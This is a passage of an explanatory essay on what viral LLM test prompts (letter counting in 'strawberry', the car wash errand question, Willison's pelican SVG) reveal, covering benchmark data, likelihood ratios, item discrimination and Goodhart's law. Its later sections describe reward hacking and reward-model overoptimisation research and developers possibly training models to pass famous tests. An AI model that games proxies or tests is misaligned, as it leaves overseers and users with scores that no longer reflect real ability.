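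Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored lowest, at 8.8%. Models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept questions that strong models had failed. They picked the questions using four of the 12 models in the final results (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). This probably lowered those models' scores relative to the others, so the ranking isn't quite fair. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

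Wu and colleagues' grader separated answers that never mentioned the impossibility from answers that recognised it but helped with the plan anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did the latter on 44.0% of all questions. The researchers then took these cases from four models and asked the models only about the underlying fact, without the errand or the figures. The models rejected the impossible claim in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but the framing of the task suppresses it.

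The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The retest covered only cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is unsurprising that the models could state it again. It left out the answers that never mentioned the problem, which are where missing knowledge would be most likely to show. For Claude Opus 4.6, those made up 41.1% of all answers, while answers that noticed the problem but complied anyway made up 13.2%. The correct answer to every bare question was also "no, this isn't possible", so a model inclined to say no would have done well without much knowledge.

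The follow-up study of the car wash question, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, contains a small example of the same gap between noticing and acting. With a long product prompt, Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs and mentioned that the car had to be there in 7, but it did both in only 2. In the other 5 runs where it mentioned the requirement, it didn't clearly recommend driving, and in the other 4 where it recommended driving, it never mentioned the requirement. Twenty runs are too few for precise rates, but the model's perfect score with a short prompt shows that it can work out the answer.

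### An optical illusion or a wider weakness?

One interpretation is that these failures resemble optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Almost everyone misjudges the lines, but nobody concludes that people can't judge distances well enough to drive. The error comes from a visual shortcut that normally works. On this view, the strawberry and car wash questions have a similar effect on language models, so they are entertaining but don't indicate a model's general ability.

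People make similar mistakes with words. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The form of the question kept them from using what they knew, which is very close to what Wu and colleagues describe. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, makes a related point about car wash puzzles. If the aim is to extract an answer other than the one you want, she says, "You can make a person do that."

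Letter counting fits the illusion reading well. The cause is largely the input format, which has no bearing on whether a model can follow an argument, and a line of code removes the problem. Uzan and Pinter also compared which counting questions each pair of models got wrong and found almost no overlap. But the weakness extends to other work with individual characters, which matters for tasks such as checking serial numbers or setting a crossword. GPT-4o did worse at finding letters than at counting them.

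The best argument for treating the car wash question the same way is that models mostly fail it when they answer too quickly. Chris Hay, also of IBM, says the failures typically come from smaller models or from models with their "thinking" switched off. If so, the question tests a model's quick answers, and people's quick answers aren't very reliable either.

Good evidence suggests that the car wash failure is part of a wider weakness. Li and colleagues found the same kind of error in questions about petrol stations, tyre shops and many other errands, and in models from several companies. One of those models, DeepSeek R1, always reasons before it answers, yet it got only 57.8% of the prompts right in which an object had to be at the destination. People do much better on questions like these. In a later study by the same researchers, human raters chose the action that met the hidden requirement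 about 96% of the time, although their ratings also helped to decide which questions were kept.

Models' failures on SaliTrap also overlap. All 12 models failed the same 207 questions (18%). If each model had failed independently at its own overall rate, we would expect only about 16. Some of the excess comes from the way Wu and colleagues selected hard questions, but the overlap is very different from the scattered errors in letter counting. They also found that the models with the strongest general reasoning avoided the most traps, so avoiding them doesn't seem to be an isolated skill.

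The strawberry failure looks mostly like a quirk, and the car wash failure mostly like a symptom of a broader weakness. That weakness isn't necessarily permanent. In Li and colleagues' later study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the car-wash type of question, while GPT-5.4 met the requirement in only 47% of its answers.

The two also differ in what a user can do about them. Anyone who has heard that chatbots miscount letters can ask for a program that counts them, but a user who has overlooked a requirement can't ask the model to take it into account until they notice it themselves.

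## How much a single answer tells you

Someone who sees a model get the car wash question right will probably think a little better of it. How much better they should think of it depends on how often a model without the relevant skill would also get it right.

Take a question that is still unknown, so that no developer has had a chance to fix it. Suppose that models with the skill it calls for pass 90% of the time and models without the skill pass 10% of the time. (I.e. skilled models sometimes slip, and unskilled ones sometimes get lucky.) The likelihood ratio compares the two figures, which are invented here:

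likelihood ratio = *P*(pass | skill) / *P*(pass | no skill) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

To use the ratio, state your opinion before the test as odds, then multiply:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If you thought the model was as likely as not to have the skill, your odds were 1 to 1. A pass raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A fail, with a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, lowers them to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

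The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one model in ten has the skill, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same pass raises them only to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. A tester who ignored the starting odds would be 90% confident.

We can also measure the answer in bits. One bit is the information you get from learning the result of a fair coin toss, or of any yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. A tester with even odds is therefore missing exactly one bit. After the test, the tester is 90% sure one way or the other, and the uncertainty left over is

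−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The answer gives about 0.53 bits of information, a little over half of the one bit needed to settle whether the model has the skill. If only one model in ten has the skill, the answer gives about 0.21 bits on average, because the tester already expects a fail. These figures change once developers fix the famous answer, because models without the skill then pass more often.

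### One run or ten

The car wash test that Wunderlich ran in February 2026 produced enough data to replace the invented figures with real ones. He ran it for Opper, a vendor, and the article on it recommends one of Opper's own features for making models more reliable. That's a reason to check the article's conclusions against the full results, which Opper offers for download.

In the forced choice between "walk" and "drive", 11 of the 53 models chose to drive on a single run. Over ten more runs each, only five models chose to drive every time.

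| Correct answers out of ten | Models | How many of these had passed the single run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 33 | 1 |

GPT-5 passed the single run and then got 7 of the next ten right. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also passed and then got 5 of ten. GLM-4.7 failed the single run but then got 6 of ten, so someone who tried Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 once each would have ranked Kimi higher, the reverse of their order over the next ten runs.

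The pass rate barely changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse". The 530 later runs contain 106 correct answers, an average of 10.6 per round of 53 models, compared with 11 in the single run. The repeated runs did show which of the 11 passes had involved luck.

If "skill" means reliably getting this one question right, we can calculate a likelihood ratio from these results. The five reliable models passed every time, while the other 48 passed 56 of their 480 runs, or 11.7%. The ratio is therefore 1 / 0.117, or about 8.6, close to the invented 9. But reliable models were rare, so the starting odds were 5 to 48. Multiplying those odds by 8.6 gives slightly less than even odds, or a probability of 47%. A model that passed once was still slightly more likely than not to fail on some later try.

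The ratio is as high as 8.6 because the short distance in the question led most models without the skill to the wrong answer, "walk", so they passed by luck much less than half the time. If they had chosen at random between two options, they would have passed half the time, and the ratio could have been at most 2.

Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that answers correctly 75% of the time would score 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time. GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

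More runs of the same question would narrow those ranges, but they would add little evidence about whether the model notices unstated requirements in general. A model that happens to favour driving will pass ten runs for that reason alone. We therefore can't multiply the odds of the broader skill by 9 for each pass, which would multiply them by about 3.5 billion after ten passes.

Results also vary with how the tester asks. GPT-OSS-120B got 1 out of 10 in Opper's test, although it's the model that favoured driving in all six wordings when Li and colleagues measured its preference before it had written anything. DeepSeek V3.2 also got 1 out of 10, but in late March it passed both times when chorrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test*, asked about a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* found that changing only the system prompt could move Sonnet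 4.6 from never passing to always passing. A pass rate therefore applies to a model with a particular wording and setup, and people who share screenshots often leave out the setup.

### What 10,000 people answered

Both informal tests assume that the question is trivial for people. Wunderlich's article opens by claiming that any human instinctively knows to drive, and chorrocks says any adult who has been to a car wash would get it right in less than a second. Commenters objected that people would fail too, so Opper checked this through Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements. Rapidata put the same question with the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive.

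With a sample that large, the chance error is under one percentage point. So the claim that anybody would get it right is false, at least for people answering in this way. (The article puts the human rate above 48 of the 53 models. By its own results, seven models beat it, so the number should be 46.)

I don't think this means that 28.5% of people would leave their car at home. The respondents had two buttons and, as Wunderlich puts it, "no time to think", and some of them probably hadn't read the question properly. The trained raters who judged similar questions for Li and colleagues scored much higher, about 96%, probably in part because they paid more attention.

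The human result mainly affects how we interpret a failure. If nearly everyone in the survey knows how a car wash works, then people who have the skill still fail about 28.5% of the time under these conditions. If people without the skill would fail 90% of the time, a failure divides the odds that someone has it by about 3, compared with 9 in the invented example. A model's hasty answer of "walk" may be similarly weak evidence that the model can't plan an errand.

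Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, with 7 out of 10, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5 answered ten times, whereas each person in the survey answered once, and 71.5% of them said "drive". Asking each person once can't show whether 71.5% of people would always say "drive" and the rest never would, or whether everyone's answer would vary from one attempt to the next.

Another objection is that the question doesn't say where the car is, or even that the user wants to wash it at the car wash. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in the 1970s that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative and has a reason for what they say. Nobody with a dirty car at home needs to ask whether to bring it. A listener who takes the question as sincere may therefore conclude that the situation is unusual, such as the car already being at the car wash. On this view "walk" is a fair answer, and the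 best reply is to ask where the car is, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

This could well explain some of the human answers. It fits the models less well, because the reasons they gave for their wrong answers in Opper's test were the short distance, fuel and the environment, not that the car was somewhere else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. The answer that best supports the objection came from Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Wunderlich replies that the car is at home, but the question never says so.

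Free-form answers let a model address ambiguity in the question. When chorrocks asked Perplexity, it recommended driving but added that walking would be right if the user meant the distance from a parking space to the entrance. Free-form answers are harder to score, though. ChatGPT 5.3's reply began with "Drive" but ended by calling walking more efficient, so a grader who read only the first word would have marked it correct.

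### Right answers for the wrong reason

Two of the 11 passes in Opper's single run came from Perplexity's models Sonar and Sonar Pro, which chose driving for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Both argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them takes energy. They cited studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

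Sonar gave the same argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking each time, so its one correct answer was luck. Sonar Pro recommended driving in four of its ten runs, again because of emissions.

The 10% in the worked example represents passes like these. A tester who reads the explanations can reject many of them. If this cut the lucky passes from 10% to 2% without rejecting any good ones, the likelihood ratio would rise from 9 to 45. A tester can therefore learn more from reading one explanation than from rerunning the question several times.

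Explanations aren't fully reliable evidence either, because a model can write a sensible reason that had little to do with its choice. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using paired questions, one with the hidden requirement and one without.

Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models with a perfect score in Opper's test. In Li and colleagues' 100 scenarios, it also chose correctly every time the requirement applied. But it chose the same kind of action in 18% of trials where the researchers had removed the requirement, compared with about 10% for the human raters. It ranked first of ten models on the original versions alone and fourth on the original and altered versions together. So some of its correct answers may have come from a preference for the cautious option.

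### Whether one question can rank models

People also use these prompts to compare models, but a single pass-or-fail question can only sort models into two groups. Opper's single run put 11 models in one group and 42 in the other. That ranks one model above the other in 462 (11 × 42) of the 1,378 possible pairs and leaves the rest tied.

It also matters whether the better models are in the group that passed. Test designers call each question in an exam an item, and they check its discrimination, meaning how much more often strong candidates get it right than weak ones. A simple measure is

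*D* = pass rate of the strong group − pass rate of the weak group

where the groups are usually the highest and lowest scorers on the whole exam. With pass rates of 90% and 10%, *D* is 0.8, which is excellent. An item that everybody passes has a *D* of 0, and so does one that everybody fails. A negative *D* means that weak candidates do better, and examiners normally remove such an item.

In Opper's results for the car wash question, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model from early 2025, got 10 out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and much more capable model from the same company, got 4. GPT-5.2 got 0, although it was newer than GPT-5. But the other models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok-4, all strong models at the time, and every Llama and Mistral model scored 0. Stronger models were probably more likely to get the question right in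 February 2026, but with exceptions this large, I wouldn't use it to choose between two particular models.

Exams can work with items that discriminate quite weakly because they contain a lot of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability of a test of *k* similar items when the results on any two of them have a correlation of *r*:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

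Reliability here means how closely the scores would agree with those from another test of the same kind, with 1 as perfect agreement. If *r* is 0.1, a single item has a reliability of 0.1, a test of ten items has 0.53, and a test of a hundred has 0.92. A question can therefore work well in a large test but be nearly useless for ranking models by itself.

Model rankings can differ even between large groups of questions. In the trap benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall. But it avoided only 30.3% of the traps where a tool lacks a property it needs, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water, while GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8%. Someone who tested both models on a single question of that type would have been more likely to conclude that GPT-5.5 was better.

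### Do better models draw better pelicans?

Pelican drawings vary in quality, but that only helps with ranking if better drawings tend to come from better models.

For a long time, the quality of a model's pelican drawings seemed to indicate how useful the model was in general. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, writes that there had mostly been "a direct correlation" between the two. The drawings from October 2024 were "junk", and by early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was producing ones that somebody could use.

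This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models improved at almost everything between 2024 and 2026. Nearly any two skills would have improved together, even unrelated ones. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better test.

Willison made his remark about the correlation on 16 April 2026, a day when it failed. He compared a 21 GB version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 running on his laptop with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen drew the better pelican, and Opus got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Qwen also drew the better flamingo on a unicycle, which suggests that it was better at this kind of drawing. But Willison very much doubted that it was the more powerful or useful model.

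The mismatch between pelican quality and model quality was milder among the leading models of November 2025. Willison thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of the group, but most practitioners considered Claude Opus 4.5 the best model for the next couple of months. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) concludes that the pelican has "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

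Willison kept running the test, so we can compare his later verdicts with the models' scores from Artificial Analysis. The verdicts in the table come from *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (Willison, 2026). The scores for Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen come from a Google chart that he reproduces.

| Model | Index score | Willison's verdict on the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 9 | Terrible |
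| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38 | Good, but both pedals are in front of the frame |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | Excellent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 54 | Starkly worse than Argon's and Carbon's |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | Pretty solid, but both legs are on the same side |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | Lovely |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Better than Hydrogen's, worse than Carbon's |

The quality of the drawings matches large differences on the index but not small ones. Argon and Hydrogen are one point apart on the index, but their drawings are far apart in quality. Reasoning settings could explain some of this. Willison later found that Hydrogen had a higher setting he had missed, and at that setting its pelican was competitive with Neon's. The judgments of quality are also one person's opinions, formed while knowing which model drew what, and he calls the whole benchmark "deeply unscientific".

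Even a real connection would look weak among the top models, because a correlation shrinks when you only compare things that are already similar. If the correlation is *r* across all models, and the abilities in a smaller group vary only *u* times as much, then under standard assumptions the correlation within that group is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If two measures have a correlation of 0.8 across a whole group, the correlation falls to about 0.32 in a subgroup with a quarter of the spread. Companies also put different amounts of effort into their models' drawing ability. Google is the only company Willison knows of whose staff have worked specifically on SVG, so its pelican drawings may make its models look better than they are.

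Two benchmarks tested drawing in code more systematically. *SVGenius* (2025) tested 22 models with 2,377 questions on understanding, editing and generating SVG. Closed commercial models beat open ones, and training for reasoning helped more than making a model larger. *VCode* (2025), which also tests models on writing SVG, found the same gap between closed and open models, with GPT-5 ahead, and concluded that models that reason well draw more faithfully. Closed and open models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the gap between them doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. A model specialised in SVG did poorly on *VCode*, which suggests that drawing well takes more than knowing the format.

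How much a drawing tells you also depends on how people score it. Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026) asked 40 models to draw a laptop and included the pelican as a "control every model passes". Scored as pass or fail, the pelican can't distinguish between those models. Willison still finds differences by comparing drawings side by side in a grid. In September he compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and he reports in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026) that Astra's drawing at its lowest reasoning setting, which cost 9.55 cents, beat Sol's at every setting. This is better evidence than one picture from each model, because the result held across all of Sol's settings.

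## Goodhart's law applied to a single prompt

The likelihood ratio of 9 in the earlier example depended on nobody having worked on the answer to the question. Once a question is famous, developers know about it too. Goodhart's law, which people usually cite here, began as a remark about central banking and now covers several effects, not all of which apply to a chatbot counting r's.

### Three statements of the law

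Central banks in the 1970s relied on stable relationships between the amount of money in an economy and things like income and prices. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, watched these relationships break down. In his later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he writes that the shocks of 1973–74, such as the jump in oil prices, would have weakened them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, in what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", he said that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

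Economists can measure money in several ways, for instance with or without savings accounts. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a 1985 study that compared the measures policymakers targeted with those they didn't in several developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure behaved differently from the others. Someone who tests a model on "cranberry" as well as "strawberry" is using the same method.

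The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that he arguably made it before Goodhart. In his version, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana in which private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and earned more when the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Most people thought this was scandalous, but they were still debating whether coaching the children on similar questions from other tests would be acceptable.

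The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which only mentions a tendency. Goodhart's fits a famous prompt better, because the prompt doesn't become useless as soon as a developer hears of it.

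### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four variants, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The causal variant fits test prompts best.

Regressional Goodhart is a matter of luck. If a score is equal to skill plus some random error, then anyone who picks the highest scores will also pick large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. With test prompts, Kimi K2.5's pass in Opper's single run was partly luck of this kind. If skill and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how much of a lead to believe:

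expected lead in skill = observed lead × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(error))

Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores. A model whose pelican scores 8 points above average is probably about 4 points above average at drawing. A higher score still indicates more skill, and a tester who knows the two variances can correct for the luck. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The effect also fits test prompts only loosely, because luck affects scores on an obscure prompt as much as on a famous one.

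Extremal Goodhart happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which it was known to work. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The strawberry question can't fail this way because its answer is either right or wrong, but the pelican prompt can to some extent. When most drawings were a mess, a recognisable bicycle was a sign of a better model. The best drawings now differ in details like caps, baskets and scenery, which may have little to do with ability.

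Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure, or something that leads to it, without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. Similarly, a narrow fix to the strawberry answer corrects that answer without making the model better at counting letters in general.

They also describe interventions on a link between the goal and the measure. If general quality tends to produce skill at counting letters, and that skill produces the right answer, a developer can intervene on the skill by training the model to count letters in any word. This general fix is a real improvement, and it makes "three" good evidence again that the model can count letters. But the answer is weaker evidence of the model's general quality than before, because the developer added the counting skill separately.

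Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody else with different goals. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A developer who trains a model to pass a famous test for good publicity would fit this category. But the category describes who acts and why, not how the measure fails, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that such people can use any of the other mechanisms. For example, a developer who deliberately inserts a memorised answer fits both the causal and adversarial variants. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. The category also requires a developer who knows about the test and sets out to pass it, which is hard to establish from outside.

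### The argument and its premises

We can write the case against famous prompts as an argument with three premises:

1. The answer tracks ability only while nobody works on the answer itself.
2. Publicity gives developers a reason to work on the answer.
3. Correcting the answer is cheaper than improving the ability.

The conclusion is that the answer comes to track ability less well.

The first premise is roughly right, but "only" is too strong, because work on the answer might also improve the ability, and one developer's fix doesn't affect other models. In the earlier example, models with the skill pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 10%. Suppose developers give half of the models in each group a stored answer that is always right. Skilled models then pass 95% of the time and unskilled ones 55%, so the likelihood ratio for a pass drops from 9 to about 1.7.

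A failure is as informative as before, because only models without the stored answer can fail, and those models haven't changed. Skilled models now fail 5% of the time and unskilled ones 45%, which is still a ratio of 1 to 9.

#### Would a lab get caught?

Publicity gives companies some reason to care about the pelican, since Google and OpenAI have both shown one in their presentations. Willison argues that they also have a reason not to train for it, because they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for all sorts of other creatures on other vehicles. If those drawings were notably worse, it would be obvious that the model had been trained for the pelican.

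This is a good argument against a narrow fix, but a much weaker one against more general training on animals riding things. In the summer of 2026, the Hacker News user OtherShrezzing suggested that a data company might be selling AI labs a private collection of well-drawn animals on vehicles. A model trained on such a collection could pass Willison's check. Willison replied that somebody would have told him about it by now, whatever confidentiality agreements they had signed. That makes a widely sold collection less likely, but a small project inside one company would be easier to keep quiet.

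In 2025 Willison also pointed out that even the best models drew "laughably awful" pelicans, so if labs were training models to draw them, the training wasn't working well. His argument was reasonable at the time, but he has since called several models' pelicans excellent or lovely.

Willison also quotes a direct denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise a score. The denial covers all SVG art, so it would rule out the animals-on-vehicles approach as well as training on pelicans. But McLaughlin was describing only one company's practice, in 2025 or earlier, and he didn't address whether pelican drawings end up in the training data by accident.

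OtherShrezzing cited the similarity of the pelicans as evidence of special training. Willison agreed that there was a bias towards a pelican cycling from left to right on a red bicycle, with blue sky and green grass, and said he hadn't considered this before. Other commenters said that cyclists usually photograph a bicycle from the side with the chain, which makes it face right, and that models tend to give conventional answers to vague requests. We would expect similar drawings with or without special training, so the resemblance is weak evidence of it. Willison said he would check whether other creatures are drawn the same way.

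#### Is the answer cheaper to correct than the ability?

The answer to the car wash question is almost certainly easier to fix than the weakness behind it. A developer can correct the answer by getting the model to say "drive", but the weakness affects many kinds of errand.

The difference in effort between memorizing the answer and learning the skill is smaller for the strawberry question. A model needs very little training to memorize the number three, but it doesn't need much to learn to count letters either. Conde and colleagues got GPT-4o's error rate for counting the letter r below 1% with a little extra training, so a developer who fixes "strawberry" has little reason to stop at that one word.

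The pelican prompt is the hardest of the three to fix without improving the model's other drawings. A model could memorise one good pelican, but people run the prompt repeatedly and would notice the same picture. To draw a different good pelican each time, a model probably has to learn something about arranging shapes, which should help with other pictures. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that even if labs had trained for pelicans, they had ended up with a surprisingly good general SVG generator. Willison jokes that his plan is to trick several labs into spending vast resources on cheating until one of them gives him a really great pelican.

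So the third premise is doubtful if "the ability" means drawing, but plausible if it means general quality, because teaching a model to draw is surely easier than making it better at everything.

The premises also don't quite prove the conclusion, because a developer can have a reason to fix an answer and an easy way to do it, and still not bother. The argument is a reason to expect many famous tests to get worse, but it can't show that a particular company changed a particular answer.

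The conclusion can be true even if no developer reacts to publicity. A model can learn the answer through contamination without anybody at the company having heard of the question. This affects a tester's likelihood ratio in the same way as if somebody had put the answer in the training data on purpose.

### Why effort moves to what people measure

Economists have studied why people with several tasks neglect the ones that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to divide their effort between tasks. They mention the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to give up on things like curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

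In a simple version of the model, the worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The strain on the worker depends on their total effort, so more work on one task makes work on the other harder. Without a bonus, the worker is happy to do a certain amount and doesn't mind how they divide it. If the employer offers even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all their effort into that task, because effort on the other one earns nothing.

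Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder working on somebody's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless when the builder does none of the unmeasured work, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed.

With a test prompt, the public is in the position of the employer, and the bonus is praise for a right answer. Developers won't put all their effort into the famous prompt, because they also earn money from general ability, which customers notice. An invented example shows how far the effort might move. A team has 10 weeks. If it spends *t* weeks on general ability, ability rises by 10√*t* points. If it spends *s* weeks on the famous prompt, the model's score on the prompt rises by 10√*s* points. Each point of ability earns the company 3 units of money, and each point on the prompt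 earns *p* units through publicity. The company earns most when

*s* / *t* = (*p* / 3)²

| Publicity value of a point (*p*) | Weeks on the prompt | Gain in prompt score | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 30 | 10 |

As the prompt gets more publicity, scores on it rise and the gain in ability shrinks by about two-thirds. Someone who looked only at those scores would think the team was doing better and better.

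The example probably exaggerates how much ability suffers. Making a model say that "strawberry" has three r's doesn't take nine weeks, so a narrow fix to that question diverts very little effort from other work. The main harm is that testers learn less from the answer.

The result also changes if work on one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer then has more reason to reward the measured task, since the unmeasured one benefits too. The pelican could be such a case if practice at drawing one helps a model with diagrams and icons. Where the tasks compete, they recommend a smaller bonus, but the equivalent for a famous prompt is the attention it gets, which no single person controls.

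### The same effect inside training

Developers face a version of this problem when they train chatbots. Having people rate every reply a chatbot writes during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, which is a proxy for people's real preferences.

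Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a chatbot's replies are optimised too far against a proxy for human ratings. They replaced the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth and called "gold". They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. Then they optimised a chatbot's replies against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring replies more likely, or best-of-*n* sampling, where the chatbot writes *n* replies and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

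For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed a simple formula:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the replies have moved from those of the original chatbot. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *α* sets how fast the replies improve at first, and *β* sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the peak would be 1.25, at *d* = 2.5, and all the improvement would be gone by *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it still held up to 60,000.

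They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are usually better in a reward model's training examples, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where the extra length helps.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can go unnoticed. A model gives one of three replies, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward depends partly on quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that happens to give the worst reply the highest reward. Anyone who checks ordinary replies will find that the reward works, because it ranks the two common ones correctly. Strong optimisation then makes the worst reply common.

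A more recent study asks how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the amount of optimisation, measured by the same divergence as before. The formula fitted their results closely, with an *R*² of 97% to 99%. Once *K* is larger than log *M*, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. More feedback raises the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

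These formulas describe comparisons between replies, so they don't directly apply to a test prompt, but the general point probably carries over. A single question contains very little information about ability, so a developer can't improve a model much by working on that question alone.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern of rising proxy scores and falling quality across different training methods and model sizes. It also reports that developers can slow this by retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but each round helps less than the last. Testers do something similar when they replace a prompt that is no longer a useful test.

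Nobody in these experiments was trying to cheat. The training process optimized the score it was given, which is another reason to think Goodhart's law doesn't depend on bad intentions.

The experiments differ from a fixed test prompt in that the quality of the replies fell. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, where too much optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. A model that has memorised "three" shows the weak form, since it is no worse at anything than before. The car wash question could produce the strong form if training a model to say "drive" also made its advice worse, for example by leading it to recommend the car to somebody who only wanted to buy a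 gift card there.

### Overfitting, contamination and saturation

People often use Goodhart's law interchangeably with three other terms, but they describe different things.

A narrow fix can cause overfitting, in which a model learns its particular training examples better than the rule behind them. Gao and colleagues suggest that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a limited set of examples and the goal is to do well on new ones too. The law can also apply without overfitting. If a developer teaches a model to count letters in every word, the model hasn't overfitted to "strawberry", but the question is still a worse guide to general quality than it was before.

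Contamination doesn't guarantee a right answer. A model may have been trained on many copies of the strawberry question and still get it wrong, especially since many posts about it quote chatbots answering "two".

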